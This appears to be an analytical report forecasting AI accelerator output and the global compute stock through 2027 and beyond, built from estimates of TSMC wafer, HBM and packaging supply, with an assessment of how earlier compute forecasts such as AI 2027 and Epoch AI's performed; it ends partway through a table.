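Accelerators need different amounts of each component, so the calculation uses an average across the expected mix. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of accelerators to fall to about a third in 2027. If one accelerator in three is a Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of HBM and the other two resemble Google's TPU v7, with 192 gigabytes each, the average is 224 gigabytes per accelerator. The estimates by Chiam and colleagues imply 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per N3 wafer, so one Rubin and two TPUs together use about 0.3 wafers, and one wafer is enough for about ten accelerators in this mix.

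If TSMC's N3 capacity grows by 25% from its mid-2026 level of roughly 2 million wafers a year, and AI gets the 86% share SemiAnalysis expects, about 2.15 million logic wafers a year would be available for AI.

SemiAnalysis's figures imply demand for about 4.3 billion gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. If manufacturers meet that demand and make 30% more in 2027, they will produce about 5.6 billion gigabytes that year. The assumed growth is higher than the roughly 20% Micron expects for DRAM supply because manufacturers are still moving wafers to HBM.

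TrendForce cites investors' projections of about 1.3 million packaging wafers at TSMC in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. If accelerators take 87% of the 2027 wafers, the share Epoch AI estimates for 2025, they get 1.74 million. Notebookcheck puts Rubin's package at 4 reticles, compared with 3.3 for Blackwell. About 14 packages of Rubin's size fit on a wafer. The example assumes that 98% of them work and that the TPUs' packages are the same size.

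**logic: 2.15 million wafers × 10 ≈ 21.5 million accelerators**

**memory: 5.6 billion GB × 0.98 ÷ 224 GB ≈ 24.5 million accelerators**

**packaging: 1.74 million wafers × 14 × 0.98 ≈ 23.9 million accelerators**

In this example, logic limits output to 21.5 million accelerators. DIGITIMES forecasts 26 million. Part of the gap is probably because the example leaves out accelerators made on processes other than N3, as well as packaging by Intel and the specialist companies. If TSMC's 5-nanometre lines made another 3 million accelerators, the logic limit would rise to 24.5 million and packaging would become the constraint.

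A Rubin counts as about 8.8 H100e and a TPU v7 as 2.3, which gives:

**21.5 million × (8.8 + 2.3 + 2.3) ÷ 3 ≈ 96 million H100e**

This result depends heavily on the mix of accelerators. If all the AI wafers went into Rubin systems, TSMC's customers would get only 13.8 million accelerators, but these would provide 121 million H100e. A shift toward more powerful accelerators can therefore lower the forecast of units while raising the forecast of computing power.

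The improvement from one chip generation to the next also depends on the number format. According to SemiAnalysis, Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit numbers. With more units and a higher clock speed as well, Rubin does about 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as Blackwell but only 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic. A developer who still trains in 16-bit would get less than half the improvement implied by the H100e figure.

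### From output to the compute stock

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total, so all companies together shipped about 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If it had been growing steadily at that rate, the quarter's shipments would be about 26% of the stock at the end of 2025, which would make that stock about 17.5 million H100e. Growth of 2.6- to 3.3-fold over the next year would bring it to between 45 and 58 million at the end of 2026. The example starts from 50 million.

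Retirements make little difference because older chips are a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI thinks a chip typically lasts three to six years, and the chips in its data for 2022 and 2023 add up to only about 1.6 million H100e, or 3% of 50 million. If every chip stopped working after exactly three years, the 3.4 million H100e sold in the first nine months of 2024 would also be lost by late 2027.

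Owners also have reason to keep old chips running during a shortage. Patel estimates that an H100 costs \$1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and he has seen AI developers agree to rent two-year-old H100s for another two to three years at as much as \$2.40 an hour. He argues that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago because better models can do more valuable work on it. The example assumes that 2 million H100e retire in 2027.

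The time from finished accelerator to working system varies. Nvidia's largest cloud customers got Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for the previous generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits \$115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates \$20 billion*. But Patel describes data-centre delays at several cloud companies, and accelerators also spend time in transit and in server factories. With an average lag of three months, the last quarter of 2026's output arrives in 2027 and the last quarter of 2027's output arrives in 2028. If quarterly output grew 2.6-fold during 2026, the carry-over from 2026 is about 12 million H100e. If output is even through 2027, 72 million of that year's 96 million arrive in time:

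**50 − 2 + 12 + 72 = 132 million H100e at the end of 2027**

The stock would grow 2.6-fold. Without the lag, the estimate would be 144 million H100e. Output will probably rise during the year, so less than three-quarters of the year's output would arrive by December. If quarterly output were 18, 22, 26 and 30 million H100e, the stock would reach 126 million.

### Raising each input by 20%

The table shows how the number of accelerators, in millions, changes when the supply of one or more components is 20% higher than assumed.

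| Change | Logic limit | Memory limit | Packaging limit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| 20% more wafers | 25.8 | 24.5 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| 20% more HBM | 21.5 | 29.4 | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| 20% more packaging | 21.5 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 21.5 |
| 20% more wafers and packaging | 25.8 | 24.5 | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| 20% more of all three | 25.8 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 25.8 |

More HBM or packaging alone would not raise output, because wafers are the constraint. More wafers alone would raise it by only 11%, because packaging would then become the constraint. Adding both wafers and packaging would raise output by 14%, at which point HBM would become the constraint. A 20% increase in TSMC's packaging capacity would therefore raise this forecast only if wafer supply also grew.

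The three limits are so close together that total output is easier to forecast than which component will constrain it. If HBM supply grew by 10% instead of 30%, the memory limit would fall to 20.8 million and memory would become the constraint, but output would be only 3% lower.

### Where fixed proportions fail

The formulas use a fixed amount of each component per accelerator, but designers change those amounts when a component is scarce. In the case with 10% HBM growth, cutting the average accelerator's memory from 224 to 217 gigabytes would restore output to 21.5 million.

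Future products are harder to forecast because the components they need may change before production starts. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as Rubin, so a given supply of HBM would equip only a quarter as many GPUs. Each package was rumoured to contain four logic dies and 16 HBM stacks. But in April, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) reported that production planning was still based on two dies. A forecaster who had used the larger design would have predicted too few GPUs and too much memory in each.

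Designers can even avoid HBM. SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* describes Rubin CPX, a chip Nvidia planned in 2025 for the part of inference that reads the user's input. The design had 60% of Rubin's 4-bit speed and used 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards. If GDDR7 takes about as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, that memory would need only about a seventh of the wafer area of Rubin's HBM. But Nvidia shelved CPX in 2026, so it is safer to leave such a substitute out of a forecast until it goes into production.

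AI designers can also outbid phone and PC makers for wafers, but this source of growth soon runs out. In the example, AI's wafer supply grows by about 80% in 2027. Another 80% increase in 2028 would require 3.9 million wafers, but TSMC would make only 3.1 million in total, even if it expanded by another 25%.

Yields also improve during a product's life. Epoch AI puts logic yields on advanced processes at 50% to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end. If Rubin's yield rose from 60% to 70%, the same wafers would supply 17% more good dies. An annual forecast should use the average yield expected over the year, because the yield at launch is usually lower.

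Finally, companies can store parts and chips from one year to the next. Nvidia (2026) reports that its inventories rose from \$21.4 billion to \$31.6 billion in the six months to late July 2026. Some of this will be components waiting for a scarcer part, so surplus memory from one year can relieve a shortage in the next. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia also had about 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably for Chinese customers who couldn't yet buy them. A perfect forecast of that year's production could therefore still have overestimated installed compute by about 0.7 million H100e.

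### Why the errors don't cancel out

Each limit could easily be wrong by 20%. For example, Epoch AI's methodology uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 packaging wafers a month for the end of 2026, and later estimates are around 130,000. Suppose each of the three limits turns out either 20% higher or 20% lower than in the worked forecast, with equal odds.

If the errors are independent, all three limits are high only one time in eight, and output then reaches 25.8 million. Half the time the logic limit is low and output is 17.2 million. In the remaining cases, a shortage of packaging or memory limits output to between 19 and 20 million. The average is about 19.1 million, 11% less than the forecast from the central estimates. A forecast that uses only central estimates tends to be too high because a shortage of one component reduces output, while a surplus of one component doesn't raise it.

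If the errors always go the same way, output is either 17.2 or 25.8 million, with equal odds. The average returns to 21.5 million, but the standard deviation rises from 2.7 to 4.3 million, and the chance of the highest result rises from one in eight to one in two.

The errors in these inputs are probably partly correlated. Strong demand leads TSMC and the memory makers to expand together, and a downturn would slow them all. Forecasters also share sources. In the worked forecast, AI's share of N3, the accelerators per wafer and the HBM supply all depend on SemiAnalysis's estimates, so if that firm is too optimistic about AI, several inputs will be too high at once. Epoch AI's simulation of 2025 supply drew every uncertain parameter independently, which probably made its intervals too narrow.

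Errors can also repeat from quarter to quarter. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's N3 shipments in 2025 are 4% to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's in all four quarters, and its total for the year is 8% higher, at 1.28 million wafers compared with 1.19 million. One possible reason is that Epoch AI assumes a price of \$20,000 per wafer throughout, when the real average may have been higher. Epoch AI's *FAQ* recommends annual totals as more reliable than quarterly ones. Annual totals help with errors of timing, such as counting a December wafer in January, but they don't correct errors caused by a wrong price.

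### Signs of future output

Some data give a forecaster years of warning and others only weeks.

| Indicator | Time before the accelerator ships | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fab construction and capital spending | About 2–5 years | The building may open with few machines |
| Orders for EUV and other machines | About 1–2 years | The fab may lack other machines or cleanroom space |
| Purchase commitments | A few months to 3 years or more | Companies report dollars, not chips |
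| Wafer starts | About 16 weeks or more | TSMC doesn't publish them |
| Finished wafers | About 10 weeks | Public figures arrive late |
| Start of packaging | About 8 weeks | Capacity figures are outside estimates |
| Installation | After shipment | Data centres may not be ready |

Equipment orders give early but imprecise information about future capacity. In October 2024, TechPowerUp relayed a report that TSMC had already ordered its packaging equipment for 2026. The report also forecast that capacity would reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2025. Epoch AI later used estimates of 65,000 to 75,000 for the end of that year, so the forecast correctly predicted rapid expansion but was 7% to 23% too high.

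Capital spending by cloud companies is harder to interpret than spending by chipmakers. Patel says that part of Google's \$180 billion budget for 2026 pays for deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029, and another part for data centres that will open in 2027. Dividing a cloud company's annual budget by the price of an accelerator would therefore greatly overstate the number it will install that year.

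Closer to when accelerators ship, the best public evidence on wafers is TSMC's quarterly revenue from each process, which it records when the finished wafers ship. But TSMC doesn't report third-quarter revenue until mid-October, when a wafer finished in early July may already be in an accelerator that Nvidia has sold. Even for a wafer finished on the last day of September, only about eight of the ten weeks of warning remain by then.

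Nvidia's work in process, reported on its balance sheet, is another early indicator of accelerator output. It consists of unfinished products, including logic dies that have arrived from TSMC but are not yet complete accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that a GPU spends one to four weeks in testing and dicing, then about eight in packaging, assembly and final tests. A jump in work in process usually points to higher sales in the next quarter, but it can also mean that chips are stuck. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, writes that problems in qualifying HBM4 slightly delayed the production ramp of Rubin. During such a delay, wafer starts can continue at a normal rate while few GPUs are finished.

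### Nvidia's supply commitments

Nvidia tells investors each quarter how much it has promised to spend on components and manufacturing capacity. The total more than tripled over six months in 2026.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| April 2026 | \$119 billion |
| July 2026 | \$279 billion |
| October 2026 | \$390 billion |

Nvidia attributed the latest increase in its commitments mainly to multi-year memory purchases (ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos*, 2026). Memory was also the main reason for the increase in the summer, when it made up as much as \$160 billion of the total, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops \$96 billion as memory commitments soar to \$160 billion*.

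The delivery schedule is more useful than the total. Nvidia expects \$69 billion of the \$390 billion to fall due by late January 2027, \$203 billion in fiscal 2028 (which nearly matches calendar 2027), \$92 billion the year after and \$26 billion later. The last two amounts, 30% of the total, therefore don't indicate output in 2027.

The \$203 billion closely fits Nvidia's own sales forecast. Nvidia's revenue should be about \$424 billion in fiscal 2027, and the company expects it to grow by 75% in fiscal 2028, to roughly \$741 billion. At the expected gross margin of 72% to 73%, the goods sold would cost between \$200 billion and \$208 billion. Some purchases will go into products sold a year later, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that Nvidia has already reserved most of what it needs to meet the forecast.

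Supply also seems to limit that forecast. In August, when Nvidia first projected growth of 70%, its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, told investors that customers' plans pointed to a doubling of demand, but that suppliers could support 70%. Analysts had expected only 44%, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026). By November, Nvidia had raised its figure to 75%, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity.

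However, neither the commitments nor the revenue forecast gives a number of accelerators. Nvidia plans to raise its prices in fiscal 2028. If they rose by 10% on average, 75% more revenue would mean only 59% more hardware. The number of accelerators also depends on memory prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia \$3.00 to \$3.30 per gigabit of HBM4 in 2027 and other large customers \$3.70 to \$4.10, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed \$530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. At Nvidia's price, \$160 billion would buy enough HBM for 21 to 23 million Rubins, compared with 17 to 19 million at the other customers' price. Both estimates are too high, because Nvidia also needs ordinary DRAM for its CPUs.

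Nvidia's commitments are an even weaker guide to world output. A contract may help a memory maker finance a new fab, but it may also only reserve chips that AMD or Google would otherwise have bought. A forecaster who added Nvidia's new commitments to an existing estimate of world HBM supply would count the same memory twice. Totals of \$530 billion or more are even less useful, since they include cloud contracts, data-centre leases and guarantees for other companies' debts.

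Nvidia may also have promised to buy more than it can sell. At a meeting in August, Huang reportedly worried about the volume of wafers and memory the company had committed to, because the large cloud companies were trying to depend less on its GPUs. Nvidia has had to write off chips before, taking a \$4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after the US government restricted exports of the H20, a GPU designed for China. Epoch AI estimates that the restrictions left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, all of which had used up wafers, HBM and packaging.

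## How published compute forecasts treated chip supply, and how they fared

Anyone who forecast compute in 2024 or 2025 had to guess how fast packaging, memory and wafer supply would grow. Sales data up to mid-2026 show which guesses were right.

### How fast the compute stock has grown

The best public record is Epoch AI's database of chip sales, last updated on 24 November 2026. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and AMD sold by dividing revenue by estimated prices. For Google's TPUs, it estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and what each chip costs. For Amazon and Huawei, it relies more on company statements and analysts' estimates.

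Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the computing power sold each quarter and found growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), which doubles sales about every seven months. Its January 2026 data total 6.9 million H100e sold by the end of 2024 and 16.5 million by the end of September 2025. With the roughly 4.5 million that designers shipped in the last quarter, the total for the end of 2025 is about 21 million. The worked forecast for 2027 was based on a steady growth rate, which gave a total of only 17.5 million for that date. This was too low because growth had already slowed.

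The 3.3-fold trend is an average that includes the surge after ChatGPT. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 but have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the data don't yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs.

The total stock grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The January data put the stock at 12.6 million H100e in mid-2025, so it would be about 33 million in mid-2026. This implies that sales in the first half of 2026 were roughly twice those of a year earlier. If second-half sales are 2.1 to 2.5 times their 2025 level, the total will reach 50 to 54 million by the end of 2026, so the worked forecast's starting point of 50 million still looks reasonable.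 Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs are growing at the top of that range. They reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter (Epoch AI), about 2.5 times the January estimate for the same quarter of 2025.

All these totals could be far off. Most of Epoch AI's intervals for individual chips span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 generation) and 3 million Blackwells by October, excluding China, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures would raise the 2025 total by about 0.9 million H100e, or 4%.

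### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its supply forecast comes from Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which separates growth in the amount of silicon from growth in the speed of each unit of silicon:

**1.65 (silicon area) × 1.35 (speed per unit of area) ≈ 2.2 times a year**

The area term counts a chip twice the size of an H100 as two chips. The speed term continues a historical trend that Epoch AI had measured. The table compares the results with Epoch AI's data, in millions of H100e. For 2026, it uses the projections above in place of measured figures.

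| Year | New compute, forecast | New compute, measured | Stock at end of year, forecast | Sold since 2022, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| 2025 | 11 | 14.2 | 18 | 21 |
| 2026 | 25 | 29–33 | 40 | 50–54 |
| 2027 | 60 | – | 100 | – |

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was 14% below the measured total, well within the uncertainty of the data. It was that close partly because he started with too many chips and then expected too little growth, and the two errors offset each other. If he had applied his growth rate for 2025 to the measured starting total of 6.9 million, he would have predicted fewer than 15 million.

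Most of the error in the starting point came from the estimate of chips that existed before 2023. Dean's figures imply about 2 million H100e, whereas Epoch AI counts 0.3 million sold in 2022. Epoch AI's count leaves out Nvidia chips sold before 2022 and several designers' chips before 2024, so the true difference is somewhat smaller. Dean's definition, unlike Epoch AI's, also excludes chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's processing power. This rules out Nvidia's H20 and Google's TPU v5e, which account for about 0.7 million of Epoch AI's 16.5 million H100e.

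The stock probably passed 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, three months ahead of the forecast. It would only have to double from its likely level at the end of 2026 to reach the 100 million forecast for the end of 2027. The worked forecast gives 126 to 132 million, partly because it counts each Rubin at its 8-bit speed, 8.8 times that of an H100. At Rubin's 16-bit speed, about four times that of an H100, the same production would bring the stock to about 106 million. The forecast of 100 million is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, though a fall in demand or a disruption in Taiwan could change that.

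### Testing the assumptions behind the total

Nvidia's sales allow a rough test of the two growth rates. In the first nine months of 2024, Nvidia sold about 2 million H100s and H200s, by Epoch AI's count. In the same months of 2025, it sold 0.68 million of them and 2.06 million Blackwells. Each Blackwell contains about twice as much logic silicon as an H100, so the 2025 total was equivalent to 4.8 million H100-sized chips. Silicon area grew 2.4-fold, while speed per unit of area grew 1.2-fold. Including the H20, a slowed-down chip for China, changes the figures to 2.0 and 1.4. Either way, silicon production grew faster than the 1.64-fold increase that Dean expected for 2025.

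*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) divides growth differently, finding that the number of chips in leading systems and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The performance figure includes gains from putting more silicon in each chip, which Dean counts as production, so it is compatible with his 1.35.

Dean expected Rubin to perform 6 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, six times the speed of an H100. It actually performs about 4 × 10¹⁵, a third less, although 8-bit speed improved much more. The number format that developers use therefore determines whether the forecast for chip speed was too high or too low.

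Dean was more accurate about packaging. TSMC had announced capacity growth of 1.6 times a year through 2026, but Dean expected it to double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages would be harder to make, which gave growth of roughly 1.65 times a year. Epoch AI's capacity estimates imply growth of nearly 1.9 times in 2025, and later estimates imply about the same for 2026. Dean's deduction was probably too large, since TSMC had fixed the early yield problem with CoWoS-L by late 2024. He made the same calculation for HBM, where a deduction was easier to justify because taller stacks fail more often.

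Dean was wrong to think it "very unlikely" that wafers would limit AI chip production within three years. He estimated that accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 3- and 5-nanometre production in 2023, and that even if accelerator production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% by 2027. His projection was accurate for 2025. Two doublings from 3% give 12%, which matches Epoch AI's first estimate of the share that the four big designers used that year.

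The forecast mistakenly treated the two process families as one pool, and an average across all advanced wafers can't show a shortage in one process. Spare 5-nanometre capacity was little help once the main designers had converged on N3. Dean had also pointed to reports that the lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity, but that slack had disappeared. Nine months after the forecast came out, C.C. Wei named wafers as the main bottleneck.

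So far, this mistake has barely reduced the accuracy of the total compute forecast, because AI companies have taken N3 wafers from other buyers. It could matter more after 2027. Dean expected wafers to become a constraint then and to slow the growth in silicon area to 1.25 times a year, the same rate that TSMC's original expansion plan implied. He seems to have identified the right long-term limit but expected it about two years too late.

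Dean's power forecast was too low. He expected AI data centres to need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the chips then in Epoch AI's database needed over 10 gigawatts. That figure covers only the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much, which puts the total above 20 gigawatts. Dean's spending forecast has been closer. He expected \$600 billion for AI data centres in 2026, and in March Patel's firm forecast about that much capital spending by Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft alone, although some of this money pays for later years and for other equipment.

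In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts and judged compute growth to be "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run. It estimated overall quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions concerned compute, so it averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the score. In a mid-2026 update, it raised the overall figure to 70–90%, but by then it had dropped the late-2025 compute predictions from the evaluation, so the higher figure is not evidence that the supply forecast improved.

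### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* whether chips, power or other limits would stop training runs from growing. Little was known about who owned chips, so its estimates had to be wide. According to Dean, its ranges for early 2024 were 400,000 to 1.4 million H100e apiece for Google and Amazon, and 150,000 to 600,000 apiece for Microsoft and Meta. The four ranges add up to 1.1 to 4 million. Dean's own estimates were near the middle of these ranges, which may help explain why his starting stock was too high.

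According to research summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chip production could support a training run 100,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030, while continuing the existing trend would require one only 10,000 times as large. The report concludes that chip supply is a significant constraint but unlikely to stop the trend before 2030 if investment continues.

The measured stock of chips supports the 10,000-fold figure. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a run 10,000 times larger would take 2 × 10²⁹. At 40% utilisation of 8-bit peak speed for 100 days, that would need about 29 million H100e, fewer than the world had in mid-2026. No developer has that many, but the number needed is no longer far beyond what the industry makes.

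A 100,000-fold increase is less certain. It would take 290 million H100e under the same assumptions. If the stock is 130 million at the end of 2027 and then grows 1.7-fold a year, from 25% more silicon and 35% faster chips, it would reach about 625 million at the end of 2030, and the run would occupy 46% of it. If the stock doubled every year instead, it would pass a billion and the run would need 28%. The study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts one company's share of the world's AI chips at 10% to 40%. The 100,000-fold figure is therefore possible only if supply keeps growing quickly after 2027 and one developer gets an unusually large share of it.

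### Would longer lead times slow growth?

Epoch AI later argued that compute growth was likely to slow soon. Investors don't know whether spending a thousand times as much would pay off, so they are more likely to increase spending in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. Larger stages also take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | Under \$30 million | Almost none |
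| Buy GPUs | \$30 million–1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | \$3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | \$10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chipmaker upgrade a fab | \$30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a chipmaker build a new advanced fab | \$300 billion | 4–5 years |

From these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over \$15 billion worth of compute, and this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, its compute would be worth a trillion dollars by about 2030. Epoch AI expected lengthening lead times to delay this by about five years, to 2035.

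The length of the delay depends heavily on how the lead times add up. Going from \$15 billion to \$1 trillion is less than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets a longer delay because it lets the delays accumulate as compute grows. The claim that lead times cause a delay is therefore much better supported than the specific date of 2035.

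Epoch AI itself discusses several objections. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if benchmarks became better at predicting what a model would earn. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size normally takes one to two years. Companies could apply for permits before they have the money, governments could help, and automation might speed up construction. Epoch AI accepts that lead times may increase only half as fast as it estimated, but still expects a slowdown.

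The slowdown has not yet appeared in the largest projects. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend \$50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025 (Epoch AI). At the earlier growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, spending would have reached about \$37 billion. OpenAI also expects its data-centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025 but still very fast. The computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

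These examples mostly test the lead times for data centres. The evidence from chipmaking fits the argument better. TSMC and the memory makers waited for proof of demand, and most of the fabs they are now building will open too late to help much before 2028. The need for new fabs arose sooner than the table suggests. Epoch AI linked it to a \$300 billion investment by one developer, but N3 capacity ran short while OpenAI was spending \$50 billion a year, because several developers sharing the same fabs were expanding at once.

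The assumption that investors wait for results looks weaker. AI companies and chip designers have signed five-year memory contracts and paid for packaging lines years before they could know what the chips would earn. Such commitments can remove the wait between stages of investment, but they can't shorten the time it takes to build a fab. A forecaster could therefore keep the table's construction times but assume a shorter pause before each new project.

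### Forecasts for 2030 and 2031

Long-range forecasts usually measure compute in gigawatts of data-centre power, and their results differ widely.

| Forecast | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | 9 GW at the end of 2024 | 435 GW by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, newer forecast | Not stated | 300 GW by 2030 |
| Europe 2031 | About 30 GW at the start of 2026 | About 370 GW by 2031 |
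| Structure Research | 2.3 GW in mid-2026 | 150 GW by 2030 |

Europe 2031 took the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast and assumed slower growth, mainly because of the limited number of EUV machines. Annual growth was 3.4-fold in the past and is about 2.2-fold now, and Europe 2031 forecasts that it will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031. An apparently earlier version of the forecast shows how the 1.25-fold figure was calculated. It takes the AI Futures Project's newer forecast of 300 gigawatts by 2030 and extends it by a year with a logistic curve, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. This gives 373 gigawatts, 24% more than in 2030.

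The number therefore comes from an existing forecast and a choice of curve. The EUV calculation only checks that the result is possible, and it assumes that AI gets about half of all EUV capacity. Europe 2031 and the AI Futures Project therefore don't count as two independent estimates. The newer 300-gigawatt forecast may also change. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project noted that its model of AI progress still used input data from the previous December, and one of its forecasters had since become more optimistic about spending on AI.

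Part of the expected slowdown also comes from measuring electrical power instead of computing capacity. Europe 2031 took the fall to 2.2-fold growth from Epoch AI's chart of power use. Computing capacity, measured in H100e, grew faster, by 2.6-fold in the latest year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Rubin will widen the gap. At Dean's estimate of 550 watts per H100e for 2027, 370 gigawatts would support about 670 million H100e. At SemiAnalysis's figure of about 350,000 Rubin GPUs per gigawatt, the same power would support over 1.1 billion H100e. The unit also affects regional comparisons. According to Europe 2031, China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, because its chips are less efficient.

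Structure Research's *AI Data Centre Capacity Forecast to Reach 150 GW by 2030* (2026) adds up the plans of individual companies and data-centre operators. Its starting point of 2.3 gigawatts is less than a tenth of Europe 2031's, and it can't include all the AI chips in use, since those alone needed over 10 gigawatts by January 2026. Yet it predicts the fastest growth of all the forecasts, 66-fold in about four and a half years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Its lower total for 2030 therefore reflects a narrower count, not a more pessimistic view of supply.

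Other forecasters begin with demand and treat chip supply as secondary. *The AI Power Surge*, from the American think tank CSIS, bases its scenarios on how quickly earlier technologies spread. In the fastest scenario, AI adds 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the US grid by 2030 and performs 7 × 10³⁰ operations in total, equal to about 110 million H100s running at peak 8-bit speed for a year. CSIS thought technological progress could overcome limits on GPU production and saw electricity as the larger obstacle. Given the N3 shortage, that judgement seems too optimistic about chips.

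*Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI-generated video, goes further and leaves supply limits out of its model. In its mass-adoption scenario, video output grows 60-fold between 2026 and 2030, and the number of GPUs grows with it. The study acknowledges that the supply of packaging and memory could prevent this. The scenario is useful for estimating how many chips people might want, but forecasting how many they will get requires a separate calculation of what factories can make.

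## From world supply to the largest training run

The world's stock of accelerators doesn't by itself determine how large a training run can be. Many companies share the stock, and each developer divides its own part between training, experiments and serving users. A forecast of the largest run therefore needs several more terms:

**training compute = world stock × developer's share × part used for the run × speed × utilisation × time**

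Suppose the first three terms give one million H100e. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilisation for 100 days:

**1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP**

An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so the same run would total about 6.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The number format matters even more for Rubin GPUs, whose 16-bit speed has improved much less. Rubins equivalent to a million H100s would total only 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit.

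The table applies the formula to a stock of 130 million H100e, roughly the worked forecast for the end of 2027, using 8-bit arithmetic.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Part used for the run | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Duration | 60 days | 100 days | 180 days |
| H100e in the run | 1.3 million | 3.9 million | 10.4 million |
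| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁷ | 2.7 × 10²⁸ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The high result is about 30 times the low one, even though both assume the same number of chips in the world. The terms are unlikely to be all low or all high at once, but a 20% error in chip production still matters much less than a wrong guess about how one company uses its chips.

The 40% in the last column comes from Dean, who assumed that a leading developer would use that much of its compute for training until 2026. This includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and the post-training that follows. For a model trained between July 2025 and February 2026, he multiplied a world stock of 18 million H100e by the developer's 9% share and by the 40% used for training. The result is about 650,000 H100e, which would perform 4 × 10²⁷ operations in eight months at 30% utilisation.

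The chips also have to exchange data quickly during a run. Dean estimated that OpenAI was renting the equivalent of 460,000 H100s by the end of 2024, but that its largest cluster had only about 100,000. He thought the links between its suppliers' data centres were probably too weak for a larger run. The size of a developer's largest cluster can therefore limit its largest run, even when the developer has many more chips elsewhere.

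### Who uses the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. It concluded that the five developers with the most compute together probably had less than half of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gave more detailed estimates. The last column below shows them as shares of the 16 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks were operating at the time.

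| Developer, end of 2025 | Million H100e | 90% range | Share of world |
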